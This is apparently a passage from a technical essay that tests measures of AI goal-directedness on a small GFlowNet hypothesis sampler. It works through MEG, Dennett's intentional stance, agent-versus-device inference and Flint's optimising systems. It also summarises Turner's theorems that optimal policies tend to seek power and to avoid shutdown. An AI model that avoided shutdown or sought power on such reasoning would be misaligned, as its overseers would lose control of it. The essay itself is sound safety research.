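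The proof also assumes that the response to a given output doesn't depend on the policy that produced it. People often violate this assumption. For example, a biologist who learns that "both" comes up in every sample will take less notice of it. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly criticize MEG in general for treating everything around the system as a fixed mechanism, although in practice other agents adapt to the system.

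### Low scores and changed conditions

A low score is weak evidence that a system has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score is misleadingly low if we measure the wrong outcome. The system may also be pursuing a goal incompetently. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of behavioural measures in general. In its experiments, a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, moved through grid mazes to a goal, and it chose the best move less often as the mazes became larger and more cluttered. In mazes with a useless key, 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. We can't tell from the moves alone whether such a mistake reflects a second goal or confusion, which is one reason Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal states.

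Another limitation of MEG is that rare behaviour barely affects it, because it averages over what the system usually does. A sampler that behaved quite differently after one unusual dataset in a million would score almost the same as one that never did. Conversely, MacDermott and colleagues note that two nearly identical policies can receive very different scores if a small early difference leads them into different situations.

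"Measuring Goal-Directedness" suggests that scoring a system again after an intervention might separate its real goals from accidental ones, but leaves this to future work. In our example, the sampler initially scores 0.106 nats for $\log R$. New data then cut the reward for "both" from 4 to 1. The frozen sampler scores only 0.022 for the logarithm of the new rewards, because it still produces "both" half of the time. Retraining raises the score to 0.153. The frozen sampler and the sampler with its training start with the same step probabilities, so a single measurement before the change can't distinguish them, but a second one after it can.

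## The intentional stance and its Bayesian version

MEG compares a goal-based prediction with a random guess. Dennett's test is harder to pass, because ascribing a goal must predict a system better than the other methods available to us. For a GFlowNet, one of those methods is very good, because its developers can tell us that it samples hypotheses in proportion to the reward.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

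*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, we work out the move from the state of the circuits and the laws of nature, which would succeed in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume every part does its job, so someone who has the program can predict the move by following its instructions by hand. From the intentional stance, we also assume the design is good, ask what goals and information the machine has, and predict that it will make the most rational move.

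A broken wire can defeat a prediction from the design stance, while a weakness in the program can defeat one from the intentional stance even if the computer runs as designed. Dennett therefore expected the intentional stance to be useful when we have reason to think that the design is close to optimal and doubt that we could predict the system from its design or its physics. The best chess programs of the time met both conditions, as they had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the code. If we keep finding irrational behaviour, we return to the design stance.

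Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) turned this into a claim about what beliefs and desires are. A system has them if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, and it needs nothing more. Dennett answers the objection that this criterion admits everything, even a lectern, which behaves just like a rational being that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He excludes the lectern because we already knew that it wouldn't move and chose the belief and the desire to fit. The same reasoning rules out the utility that makes a loaded die soft-optimal, because we chose that utility to fit odds we already knew.

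### What a goal adds to "it samples in proportion to R"

The description "it samples in proportion to R" takes the design stance, because it states what the network does when it works properly without mentioning the weights. From this description and the four rewards, we can predict that "both" will make up half of a long run of samples. If we also know the backward policy, we can predict the probability of every step.

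The obvious goal to ascribe is a high reward. A rational system with that goal would build "both" every time, so this prediction is wrong about half of the samples. The soft objective, with its bonus for randomness and its correction for routes, makes the predictions exact. But we chose that objective by looking at the design description, much as we fitted the lectern's desires to its immobility. It yields the forward policy we started with, so ascribing the goal hasn't helped us predict any of the samples.

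Dennett considers the objection that this makes agency depend on how clever the observer is. He argues that Martians who could predict all human behaviour from physics would still miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order the same shares with many different movements of fingers and vocal cords, and someone who tracks only the movements won't see that they are interchangeable. GFlowNets have a similar pattern, because two networks with quite different weights can sample the same distribution. But "it samples in proportion to R" already captures what those networks share, so here the design stance is enough to see the pattern.

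The frozen sampler also resembles Dennett's simplest example, the thermostat. An engineer could connect a thermostat's control mechanism to a water tank or a train, and it would regulate the water level or the speed, so we have little reason to credit it with beliefs about heat. The sampler's table of step probabilities would also work for any two things that may be present or absent, such as two faults in an engine, if the rewards were the same. Dennett thinks that a system's beliefs gain more specific content as it acquires more ways to sense and affect its surroundings, because fewer such substitutions then work. The frozen sampler senses only its own partly built hypothesis.

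### When the reward is unknown or training is incomplete

A defender of the intentional stance can reply that the design description is available only when we know R and training has converged. In practice, we may not know R, and training may not have converged.

Incomplete training doesn't favour the intentional stance. If the network has not converged, "it samples in proportion to R" and "it soft-optimises $\log R$ with the correction for routes" are both false. Tiapkin and colleagues proved that the two phrases describe the same policy, so they are wrong about the same samples by the same amount. The vaguer prediction that a half-trained sampler will produce better hypotheses than chance can still be true. Dennett counts such predictions as a strength of the intentional stance, since we can rarely name a chess player's exact move but can rule out most of the legal ones. But anyone who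 knows what the training program does would expect the same improvement without ascribing a goal.

The reply is better when R is unknown. Someone who watches a sampler with thirty candidate mechanisms may never see the same hypothesis twice, so counting frequencies won't help. A guess such as "it's after simple hypotheses that fit the data" could predict a good deal, but the observer could equally say that the sampler is *for* finding such hypotheses. Dennett notes that the design stance already relies on the idea of function, which refers to a purpose. That purpose may be the developers' own, and an observer can use it without assuming that the sampler reasons about how to achieve it. An observer who doesn't know R therefore needs some idea of what the sampler is for, but doesn't need to treat it as a rational chooser.

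### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. An observer sees a system receive inputs $x$ and return outputs $y$, and considers two hypotheses. If the system is a device, some rule $d$ maps its history directly to probabilities for the next output. If it is an agent, it chooses outputs that serve some utility function $u$ in its environment. The observer doesn't know which rule or which utility, so each hypothesis is a weighted mixture:

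$$M_{\text{dev}}(y\mid x)=\sum_d w_d\,d(y\mid x),\qquad M_{\text{agt}}(y\mid x)=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(y\mid x).$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the behaviour expected of an agent with utility $u$, and the weights $w$ are prior probabilities. The observer gives each mixture a prior of 1/2, and Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid y,x)=\frac{M_{\text{agt}}(y\mid x)}{M_{\text{agt}}(y\mid x)+M_{\text{dev}}(y\mid x)} .$$

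The model allows agents to make mistakes. An $\varepsilon$-greedy agent takes a best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$. The observer doesn't know $\varepsilon$ either, and averages over all values from 0 to 1.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis allows four possible goals, one for each balloon. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle reacts only to its last move and to what is in the cell in front of it, and the observer learns these reactions from the data. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of each path in nats. Lower numbers mean better predictions, and a difference of 2.3 changes the odds between the two hypotheses by a factor of ten.

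| Behaviour of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device (probability 0.92) |

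These verdicts mostly match what a person would say, but the fifth depends on a special agent model that can switch goals. With the ordinary model, the agent's figure for the same path is 92.1, and the verdict changes from agent to device.

The paper also discusses AlphaGo's policy network, which reacts to the position on the board and can play Go well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short, so there is strong reason to take the intentional stance toward it. A trained GFlowNet is also a long list of weights with a short description, but that description belongs to the design stance, which Orseau and colleagues set aside in a footnote. In the most general version of their test, the device mixture contains every computable rule for producing outputs, which would include one that samples in proportion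 to R. We therefore treat the flow description as a device.

### The test applied to the four-hypothesis sampler

*Agents and Devices* doesn't score a GFlowNet, so the arithmetic here is our own. To keep it simple, we give each mixture one member and leave out the dummy choice that MEG required. The device is the flow description, and the agent is an $\varepsilon$-greedy maximiser of R. The agent's best steps are always those that add a missing mechanism, since "both" has the highest reward. With probability $\varepsilon$, it picks at random from *all* available steps, including the best ones, as is standard in reinforcement learning.

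At the start, this agent stops with probability $\varepsilon/3$ and adds each mechanism with probability $1/2-\varepsilon/6$. After one mechanism, it stops with probability $\varepsilon/2$ and otherwise adds the other. The real sampler stops at once on 1/8 of its paths, stops after one mechanism on 3/8, and goes on to "both" on 1/2. The agent model therefore gives its paths an average log probability of

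$$\tfrac18\log\tfrac{\varepsilon}{3}+\tfrac78\log\Big(\tfrac12-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{6}\Big)+\tfrac38\log\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac12\log\Big(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big).$$

This is highest at $\varepsilon=2/3$, so the best-fitting maximiser acts at random two thirds of the time.

| Description of the sampler | Average log probability per path (nats) |
|---|---|
| random steps | −1.705 |
| ε-greedy maximiser of R, with ε = 2/3 | −1.629 |
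| flow description | −1.560 |

Ascribing the goal to the sampler predicts its steps better than assuming they are random, but the improvement is only about half as large as that from knowing the flows. After 100 samples, the log-likelihood of the flow description is about 7 nats higher than that of the maximiser, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. With equal priors, the probability that the sampler is an agent is then about 0.001.

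In the version of $\varepsilon$-greedy that Orseau and colleagues use, a mistake is always one of the steps that are not best, which makes it easy to average over $\varepsilon$. With this version, the best fit becomes $\varepsilon=4/15$ with an average of −1.694, barely better than random steps. The lead after 100 samples grows to about 13 nats, a factor of nearly 700,000.

Both calculations favour the device because the observer knows the exact flows, whereas in the grid experiments the observer had to learn the device's reactions. Suppose instead that we know neither the flows nor $\varepsilon$, treat all values as equally likely beforehand, and see 96 samples in which every path turns up exactly as often as expected. The log probability of the data is −157.0 for the device and −158.0 for the standard $\varepsilon$-greedy maximiser of R. The probability of "agent" rises to about 0.28, because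 having to learn the table lowers the device's log probability by about 7 nats. This reduction grows only slowly with more data, so after 960 samples the device's log probability is more than 50 nats higher than the maximiser's. After a short run, an observer who didn't know the design would still be quite unsure.

### A different model of an agent

The device's lead disappears if we replace the $\varepsilon$-greedy agent with a soft-optimal one. A soft-optimal agent with utility $\log R$ and the correction for routes follows the forward policy exactly, so it also predicts the paths at −1.560, and the odds stay at their prior value however many samples we collect. Without the correction, the best soft-optimal agent for $\log R$ predicts them at −1.570, and the flow description leads by only about 1 nat after 100 samples.

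So the odds of 1,000 to 1 against agency came from an assumption about how agents make mistakes. The sampler stops half of the time after $a$ but only a third of the time after $b$, since stopping at $b$ gives up more reward. The $\varepsilon$-greedy model can't represent this difference, because its probability of making a mistake doesn't depend on how much reward the mistake gives up. We have no good reason to reserve the word "agent" for systems that make mistakes in that way, especially as psychologists have long described human choices with Luce's rule.

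The prior weights can also determine whether a system counts as an agent. Orseau and colleagues consider weighting each device by the length of its description, but a program of fixed length can simulate any agent, so the data could then favour the agent hypothesis by only a limited amount. They also consider a prior that penalises long computations. This has the opposite problem that everything may start to look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't apply to the planning that the agent hypothesis assumes. They suggest giving agents a lower prior by counting the length of their goal twice.

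This choice of accounting would matter a great deal for a GFlowNet, because the device's flow calculation and the agent's soft Bellman equation compute the same very large sum. If the sum counts against the device description but not the agent description, a large sampler could be classified as an agent and a small one as a device, even though both follow the same rule.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, raise a more basic difficulty for any test based on behaviour. In their framework, an observer ascribes to a system beliefs about its environment and the goal of maximising the probability that some event happens at least once. They show that every system is optimal for some choice of goal and beliefs, but that only a deterministic policy can be uniquely optimal. If a random policy is optimal, so are the deterministic policies it mixes. Every deterministic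 policy is uniquely optimal for some goal and beliefs, since we can suppose the system believes that any other action would make success impossible. The frozen sampler chooses at random, so it is not uniquely optimal for any goal and beliefs.

Limited memory is an exception. McGregor and colleagues mention the absent-minded driver, a puzzle about someone who does best by choosing at random because he can't remember which junctions he has passed. The frozen sampler doesn't remember earlier samples either. Suppose, to use our own example, that exactly one of the four hypotheses is true and the goal is to draw it in as few attempts as possible on average. A sampler without memory should then draw each hypothesis in proportion to the square root of its probability, so frequencies of 1:2:1:4 are ideal if the odds of being true are 1:4:1:16. We could therefore describe the frozen sampler as an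 agent that seeks the truth but has no memory and overconfident beliefs, and this would predict its samples as well as the flow description does.

### How much depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that goal scores are objective, partly because, on Dennett's view, several intentional descriptions of a system can be equally valid, so no score can pick out its real goal. They add that anyone who looks for intentional behaviour will find it. The results for the sampler support their view, because after the same 100 samples the odds against agency are about 1,000 to 1, nearly 700,000 to 1 or 1 to 1, depending on the model of an agent.

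Dennett replies that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that its success or failure is "perfectly objective". Two rival interpretations may predict equally well, and he counts that as an objective fact too. This defends the scores well, since anyone who compares the $\varepsilon$-greedy maximiser with the flow description will get −1.629 and −1.560. It defends the verdict less well, because the probability of 0.001 also depends on a decision about which models count as models of agents. Predictive success can't settle that decision when the same policy can be modelled either as an agent or as a non-agent.

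Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as useful heuristics if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Dennett wrote in 1971 that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. By 1981 he wanted to discourage the idea that something could be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. The earlier position suits the GFlowNet better, because its developers know R and gain nothing by ascribing a goal to it, while a user who has only the samples might find doing so useful.

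Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with those of a rational agent that has beliefs about hidden facts and acts optimally on them. This test doesn't require comparing predictions, but the observer still has to supply the decision problem to check the system against. The frozen sampler also receives no observations while it builds a hypothesis, so there is very little in its dynamics to check.

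### Small problems and accidental fits

Kenton and colleagues make two objections to *Agents and Devices*, which they interpret as a test of whether a goal compresses a system's behaviour. The first is that compression can't work for very small decision problems. If a system makes a single choice between two options, a description of its behaviour is already as short as possible. Our example is nearly that small, and its goal is no shorter than its policy. The objection doesn't hold for a sampler with thirty mechanisms, whose goal can be much shorter than its policy.

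Their second objection applies at any size. The test depends only on what a system actually does, so an accidental fit can pass for agency, as with the rock that happens to block a pipe. If someone filled in a table of step probabilities at random and happened to match the sampler's, the table and the trained sampler would get the same score, although only the sampler has any connection with the reward.

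The LessWrong discussion *grokking the intentional stance* suggests a partial remedy, requiring an intentional model to predict new situations as well as old ones. To test this, we cut the reward for "both" from 4 to 1, as before. If the sampler isn't retrained, the flow description for the new rewards predicts its paths at −1.783 nats, worse than the −1.705 for random steps. After retraining, the flow description scores −1.471 and random steps −1.653. The test now separates a policy that adapts to the new reward from one that only matched the old one. It still can't separate the design stance from the intentional stance, because the corrected soft-optimal agent gets the same scores as the flow description in both cases.

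## Other behavioural tests: disturbance, look-ahead and unused capability

Changing the reward shows whether a sampler adapts from one round of training to the next. Another kind of test disturbs a system during a run. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimising system as one that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed.

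One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still arrives at the same answer. Billiard balls fail the test because moving one while they are rolling changes where they come to rest. A bottle cap fails too. It keeps water in the bottle, but the water was there to begin with, so the target set is no smaller than the basin.

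### Pushing the sampler off course

Flint doesn't discuss GFlowNets, so this application is our own. If all four finished hypotheses count as targets, the sampler always reaches one, but so does an untrained network, because every path in the construction graph ends at a finished hypothesis. If only "both" counts, the sampler reaches it half the time. Its output has an entropy of 1.21 nats, out of a maximum of 1.39 for four hypotheses, so it hardly narrows down the outcome.

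Suppose someone forces the sampler into state b at the first step. It goes on to "both" with probability 2/3 and stops at "b" with probability 1/3. The rewards still within reach are 4 for "both" and 1 for "b", so a sampler that compensated for the push would produce "both" 4/5 of the time. This sampler does so less often because only half of the flow into "both" comes through b. If the designers sent all of that flow through b, the sampler would respond correctly to this push, but it would never reach "both" after a push into a. No backward policy therefore gives the right response to both pushes.

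The sampler also can't remove b once it is added, so "neither" and "a" are out of reach for the rest of the run. The push raises the average reward from 2.75 to 3 because it rules out stopping at "neither". A test that only checked whether the reward recovered would not detect the disturbance.

We could instead treat the frequencies over a long run as the target. Suppose someone replaces the first 100 of 1,000 samples with "neither". A system steering towards the right frequencies would print "neither" less often afterwards. The frozen sampler keeps printing it an eighth of the time, so "neither" makes up about 21% of the total instead of 12.5%. More samples would dilute the error, as with a die.

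The sampler together with its training does better. If someone scrambles some of the weights halfway through training, gradient descent will usually repair them, much as the square-root program repairs its guess. The combined system is also what Flint calls retargetable, since a small change to the stored reward sends the same process towards a different distribution. But its basin of attraction is limited. Suppose the scrambled network almost always stops at once. If training uses only paths from the current policy, nearly all of them end in "neither", and training can bring the loss on that path close to zero by lowering the estimate of the total reward from 8 to 1. Recovery then depends on exploration, which means training on paths from a more random policy.

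### Samplers that can undo a step

Some GFlowNets can backtrack. *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (2025) develops the theory for graphs with cycles, which occur in standard reinforcement learning environments and in puzzles such as Rubik's cube. In these graphs, the flow through a state depends on how many times the sampler is expected to visit it. Paths can be any length, so *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* (2026) treats minimising their average length as a natural aim of training.

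To see whether backtracking helps, we can let the four-hypothesis sampler remove mechanisms as well as add them. We add the same extra flow in each direction between every pair of neighbouring states. The additions cancel out, so the sampler still produces each hypothesis with the right probability if nobody interferes. With one extra unit, for example, the sampler in state b stops with probability 1/5, adds a with probability 3/5 and removes b with probability 1/5.

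| Extra flow in each direction | Average number of states visited | Share of "both" after a push into b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 12.4 | 0.53 |

As the extra flow grows, the share of "both" returns towards its undisturbed value of 0.50, because the sampler moves around for long enough that the effect of the push fades. This also makes the paths longer, so training that minimised path length would favour the first row, where the sampler can undo a step but never does. Being able to backtrack is therefore not enough for recovery, and the usual training objective for such samplers makes recovery less likely.

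Recovery isn't strong evidence of agency either. Markov chain Monte Carlo recovers from a disturbance if it runs long enough, and few people would call it an agent. A tree is one of Flint's clearest examples of an optimising system because it regrows after someone cuts it down, but he treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimising systems. Conversely, a program that solves an equation in a single step may give a good answer, but it has no intermediate guess to disturb.

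### The flow as look-ahead

The sampler fails to compensate for a push, but its steps do take account of what lies ahead. The flow through a state is a weighted sum of the rewards still reachable from it:

$$F(s)=\sum_x R(x)\,P_B(s\mid x),$$

where $P_B(s\mid x)$ here means the probability that the backward policy, starting from the finished hypothesis $x$, passes through $s$. For state a this gives $2+\tfrac12\cdot4=4$, the flow we calculated at the beginning.

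Later hypotheses affect the first step even if the sampler has no preference among them. With a reward of 1 for each, the flow through the start is 4 and the flows through a and b are 1.5 each. The sampler stops at once with probability 1/4, whereas a network that picks steps at random stops with probability 1/3. This departure from random steps gave the flat reward a positive score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. With thirty mechanisms, random steps end the construction immediately once in 31 runs, but the flat-reward sampler does so once in $2^{30}$, because the hypothesis with no mechanisms is one of $2^{30}$ hypotheses.

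A system that avoids stopping because more possibilities lie ahead resembles a well-known concern about AI agents. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. They define the power of a state as the average value that an optimal policy could obtain from it over many possible reward functions:

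$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb E_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best achievable total reward from $s$ under the reward function $R$, and $\gamma$ is the discount rate, which gives later rewards less weight when it is below 1. The formula subtracts the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent can't control. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can choose between two permanent destinations has a power of 2/3 when $\gamma$ is close to 1, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

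The main theorem concerns policies that maximise average reward over unlimited time. Suppose one set of final destinations is larger than another, meaning that relabelling states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. Suppose also that neither set overlaps with the remaining destinations. Then ending up in the larger set is optimal for at least as many reward functions as ending up in the smaller one. The count covers every way of rearranging a given reward function's rewards among the states. If shutdown is a state with no exit and the agent could reach several other permanent states instead, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

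The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully and policies that are exactly optimal. The count also gives every arrangement of rewards equal weight, although designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits but expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. An action can also lead to a state with more power yet be optimal less often. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, gives an example with random rewards in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with a power of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

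### Options in a graph and power in the world

The theorem applies to a reward maximiser on our construction graph if we treat each finished hypothesis as a state that the maximiser never leaves. There are twelve ways to arrange the rewards 1, 2, 1 and 4 among the four hypotheses. Stopping at once is optimal in three of them, adding a first is optimal in six, and adding b first is optimal in six. The last two counts overlap because either first step can lead to "both".

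A GFlowNet shows the same tendency, although it isn't an optimal policy in this sense. Averaged over the twelve arrangements, it stops immediately a quarter of the time, exactly as often as the maximiser does. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result from optimal policies to any decision-maker that can be redirected by changing a parameter, even one that chooses at random. The sampler, together with its training, fits this description. It is more likely to produce a hypothesis that contains *a* than "neither" in eight of the twelve arrangements, less likely in three, and equally likely in one.

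So the sampler does keep options open, but those options are hypotheses. Adding a keeps "both" available without giving the sampler money, computing power or access to a laboratory. Stopping a construction is also different from shutting down the computer. Every path in an acyclic graph has to stop, and the next run begins at the start whatever the last one produced. No state in the graph represents the computer being switched off, so no flow can lead around that event.

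This defence depends on what the graph contains. Developers could use the same training method as for a hypothesis sampler to train a GFlowNet to build sequences of purchases, commands or movements, with a reward for what those sequences achieve. The states would then represent situations in the world, and the flow into a state with many exits would favour power in the ordinary sense.

### Unused capability

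Another way to test for a goal is to ask how much of its ability a system uses to pursue it. This addresses the objection of Arghal and colleagues that incompetence can look like the lack of a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a system's performance with the best it could achieve at its own level of ability:

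$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{r-r_{\text{random}}}{r_{\text{best}}-r_{\text{random}}}.$$

Here $r$ is the system's average total reward, $r_{\text{random}}$ is the average for a policy that picks actions at random, and $r_{\text{best}}$ is the highest average that any policy with the system's level of ability could reach. A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, even if it does the task badly. A score of 0 means it does only as well as the random policy, and a negative score means it does worse.

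The difficulty is estimating the best achievable performance. Everitt and colleagues gave eight language models tasks with three to five blocks of different heights. In one task, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. A simulation then used the model's errors on that test to calculate how high a tower the model would build if it measured as carefully in the larger task.

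Most models fell short of that level. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Long contexts didn't fully explain the decline, because models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same subtasks in a single conversation. The scores also didn't simply measure success. On a task with random disturbances and irrelevant Wikipedia passages, no model performed perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high because they did about as well as their abilities allowed.

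The ranking of the models was similar across the four main tasks, and broadly similar in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. These results are decent evidence that the measure captures something general about a model, though all the tasks involved stacking blocks. The measure covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model trained to keep its answers short might score badly because it is pursuing that goal instead.

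### Why a perfect sampler looks half-hearted

We can calculate the same score for the four-hypothesis sampler, with a high reward as the goal. Random steps average 2.17, the trained sampler 2.75 and a maximiser 4. The network could represent a policy that practically always builds "both", so we take 4 as the best achievable. The score is

$$\frac{2.75-2.17}{4-2.17}\approx0.32.$$

The sampler has to give up reward to match the posterior, so it could score 1 only by sampling from the wrong distribution. A low score therefore doesn't suggest little effort, as it might for a language model. Some perfect samplers score below zero. If the rewards for "neither", "a", "b" and "both" are 3, 2, 2 and 3, a perfect sampler averages 2.6 and taking random steps averages 2.67, which gives a score of −0.2.

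The same sampler scores 1 if the goal is the soft value, which adds the entropy bonus and the correction for routes, because no policy has a higher soft value. Everitt and colleagues can set the goal by writing it in the prompt. The frozen sampler takes no instructions, so we have to choose which goal to test it against, and that choice changes the score from 0.32 to 1.

A low score for reward-seeking also gives little reassurance about a deployed pipeline, because a few lines of code around the sampler can add nearly all the reward-seeking that its training left out. If a user draws five hypotheses and keeps the one with the highest reward, the average reward rises to 3.94 and the score to 0.97, with no change to the network. Most of that score comes from the selection, since keeping the best of five random constructions scores 0.84.

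Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that taking ability into account might solve some puzzles for behavioural measures, such as a stone that "craves" cheese but can't move. But the stone's best achievable performance equals random performance, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score. The same happens with a flat reward, where every policy collects the same amount.

### Optimal policies for random rewards

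Everitt and colleagues need to know the goal before they can measure how well a system pursues it. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead ask whether a policy looks like the solution to *some* randomly chosen goal. Their basic score is

$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{optimal for a random reward function})}{P(\pi\mid\text{picked at random})}.$$

Calculating these probabilities directly is usually impossible, so Xu and Rivera generate many policies of both kinds and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a policy a probability $p$ of having come from a reward function, and both kinds are equally common, $G=p/(1-p)$. To favour simpler goals, they also use sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states or steps.

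They tested this on about 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions, where the agent could always stay in place. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in place. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed stayed in place less often and kept more states within reach, as Turner and colleagues' work would predict.

Our construction graph is small enough that we can compute $G$ without a classifier if we consider only deterministic policies. There are twelve of these, since a policy picks one of three steps at the start, one of two at a and one of two at b. We give the hypotheses independent random rewards and, when "both" is best, toss a coin to decide which of the two routes to it counts as optimal. The policy that reaches "both" through a, and would also continue to "both" from b, is optimal with probability 1/8. A random draw picks it with probability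 1/12, so $G = (1/8)/(1/12) = 1.5$. If we change the policy to stop at b, $G$ falls to 0, because going to "both" is optimal only when "both" is the best hypothesis, and in that case stopping at b is not optimal. $G$ therefore detects an inconsistency that reward alone wouldn't reveal, since the altered policy still builds "both" every time.

The GFlowNet isn't one of the twelve, because it chooses at random. Always taking its most likely step gives a policy with $G=1.5$, however we break the tie at a, but that policy no longer samples from the posterior. To score the actual sampler, we would need a collection of random policies for comparison. Xu and Rivera allow for near-optimal policies that sometimes take a random action, but these represent the sampler's choices poorly. We could use soft-optimal policies instead, but every policy that gives each available step a positive probability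 is soft-optimal for some reward. The score would then depend on which rewards and backward policies we assumed to be common. We would also have to train the classifier on construction graphs, where no step stays in place, so it would lack the best clue from the original experiment.

Xu and Rivera also tried a version of the test that uses a network's internal activations. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model, on mathematics problems, with a training loss that covered either every token or only a few random ones. A classifier could tell from the activations which loss had been used, even when they fine-tuned the model on a different set of problems. They treat the sparser loss as analogous to a sparse reward, and therefore to greater goal-directedness.

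GFlowNets show why this inference needs care. Trajectory balance gives one loss for a whole path, while detailed balance gives one for every step. With the same reward and the same fixed backward policy, perfect training under either loss leads to the same forward policy. A classifier might still learn to tell the two networks apart by their activations, but it would be detecting which loss was used in training, since the networks would behave identically.

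### Ngo's six abilities

None of these tests measures whether a system has a conception of itself or the world. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, argues that neither expected utility maximisation nor the intentional stance captures goal-directed behaviour well enough. He distinguishes the objective designers give a system from the goals the system itself wants to achieve, and lists six abilities that make up goal-directed agency. The verdicts below are our own and apply to the frozen sampler.

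| Ability | What it involves | Does the frozen sampler have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | understanding that one is part of the world and affects it | No. Its states describe partly built hypotheses, and none of them describes the sampler. |
| Planning | considering many possible courses of action | No, as far as its design goes. It draws one step at a time and compares no sequences, though a large network might learn to plan internally. |
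| Consequentialism | choosing plans by the value of their outcomes | In part. Its steps reflect the rewards at the ends of paths, but it doesn't pick the best one, and the rewards don't measure effects in the world. |
| Scale | caring about effects that are far away or far in the future | No. Its look-ahead ends when the hypothesis is finished. |
| Coherence | acting as a unified whole in support of one plan | In part. All its step probabilities fit a single reward function, but it spreads its samples over four hypotheses. |
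| Flexibility | adapting plans when circumstances change | No. It keeps the same step probabilities after new data and makes no correction after a push. |

Counting the training process as part of the system changes the verdict on flexibility, because retraining adapts the policy to new rewards and construction rules. Retraining doesn't give the sampler self-awareness or a wider scale, since the retrained network still works only with partly built hypotheses. A deployed pipeline that includes the biologist has all six abilities, but it would have them even without the GFlowNet.

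## Belief or preference: what the reward stands for

The Scientist AI proposal relies on a criterion that none of these tests covers, because it depends on what a system prefers. Bengio and colleagues consider three "pillars" necessary for dangerous agency, and treat each as a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system and the changes it can make with them. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can't move, has none, however intelligent they are. Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment, and this is the pillar that a GFlowNet in a Scientist AI is supposed to lack.

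A system is goal-directed if it breaks "an a priori symmetry", meaning that it favours one environmental outcome over another when the two are otherwise equal. A chess program meets this definition because it favours winning over losing. Bengio and colleagues say that a classifier, which estimates the probability that a case belongs to a certain class, has no goal if developers train it on log likelihood, because its estimates follow from its observations. If developers artificially give one class twice the weight of another, the classifier has a preference.

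We can calculate what the extra weight does. Suppose a fraction $p$ of similar cases belong to the class and the classifier answers $q$. Its average score without and with the double weight is

$$p\log q+(1-p)\log(1-q)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2p\log q+(1-p)\log(1-q).$$

The first is highest at $q=p$ and the second at $q=2p/(1+p)$. If $p=1/8$, the best $q$ rises from 1/8 to 2/9, so the classifier overstates how common the class is.

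### Two samplers with the same rewards

We can apply the criterion to a GFlowNet by comparing two samplers with the same rewards, 1, 2, 1 and 4. The first is the biologist's, and its rewards are prior times likelihood. The second belongs to a chemist who can attach two chemical groups, a and b, to a base molecule. The four possible compounds would sell for 1, 2, 1 and 4 thousand dollars a gram, and the chemist uses these prices as the rewards.

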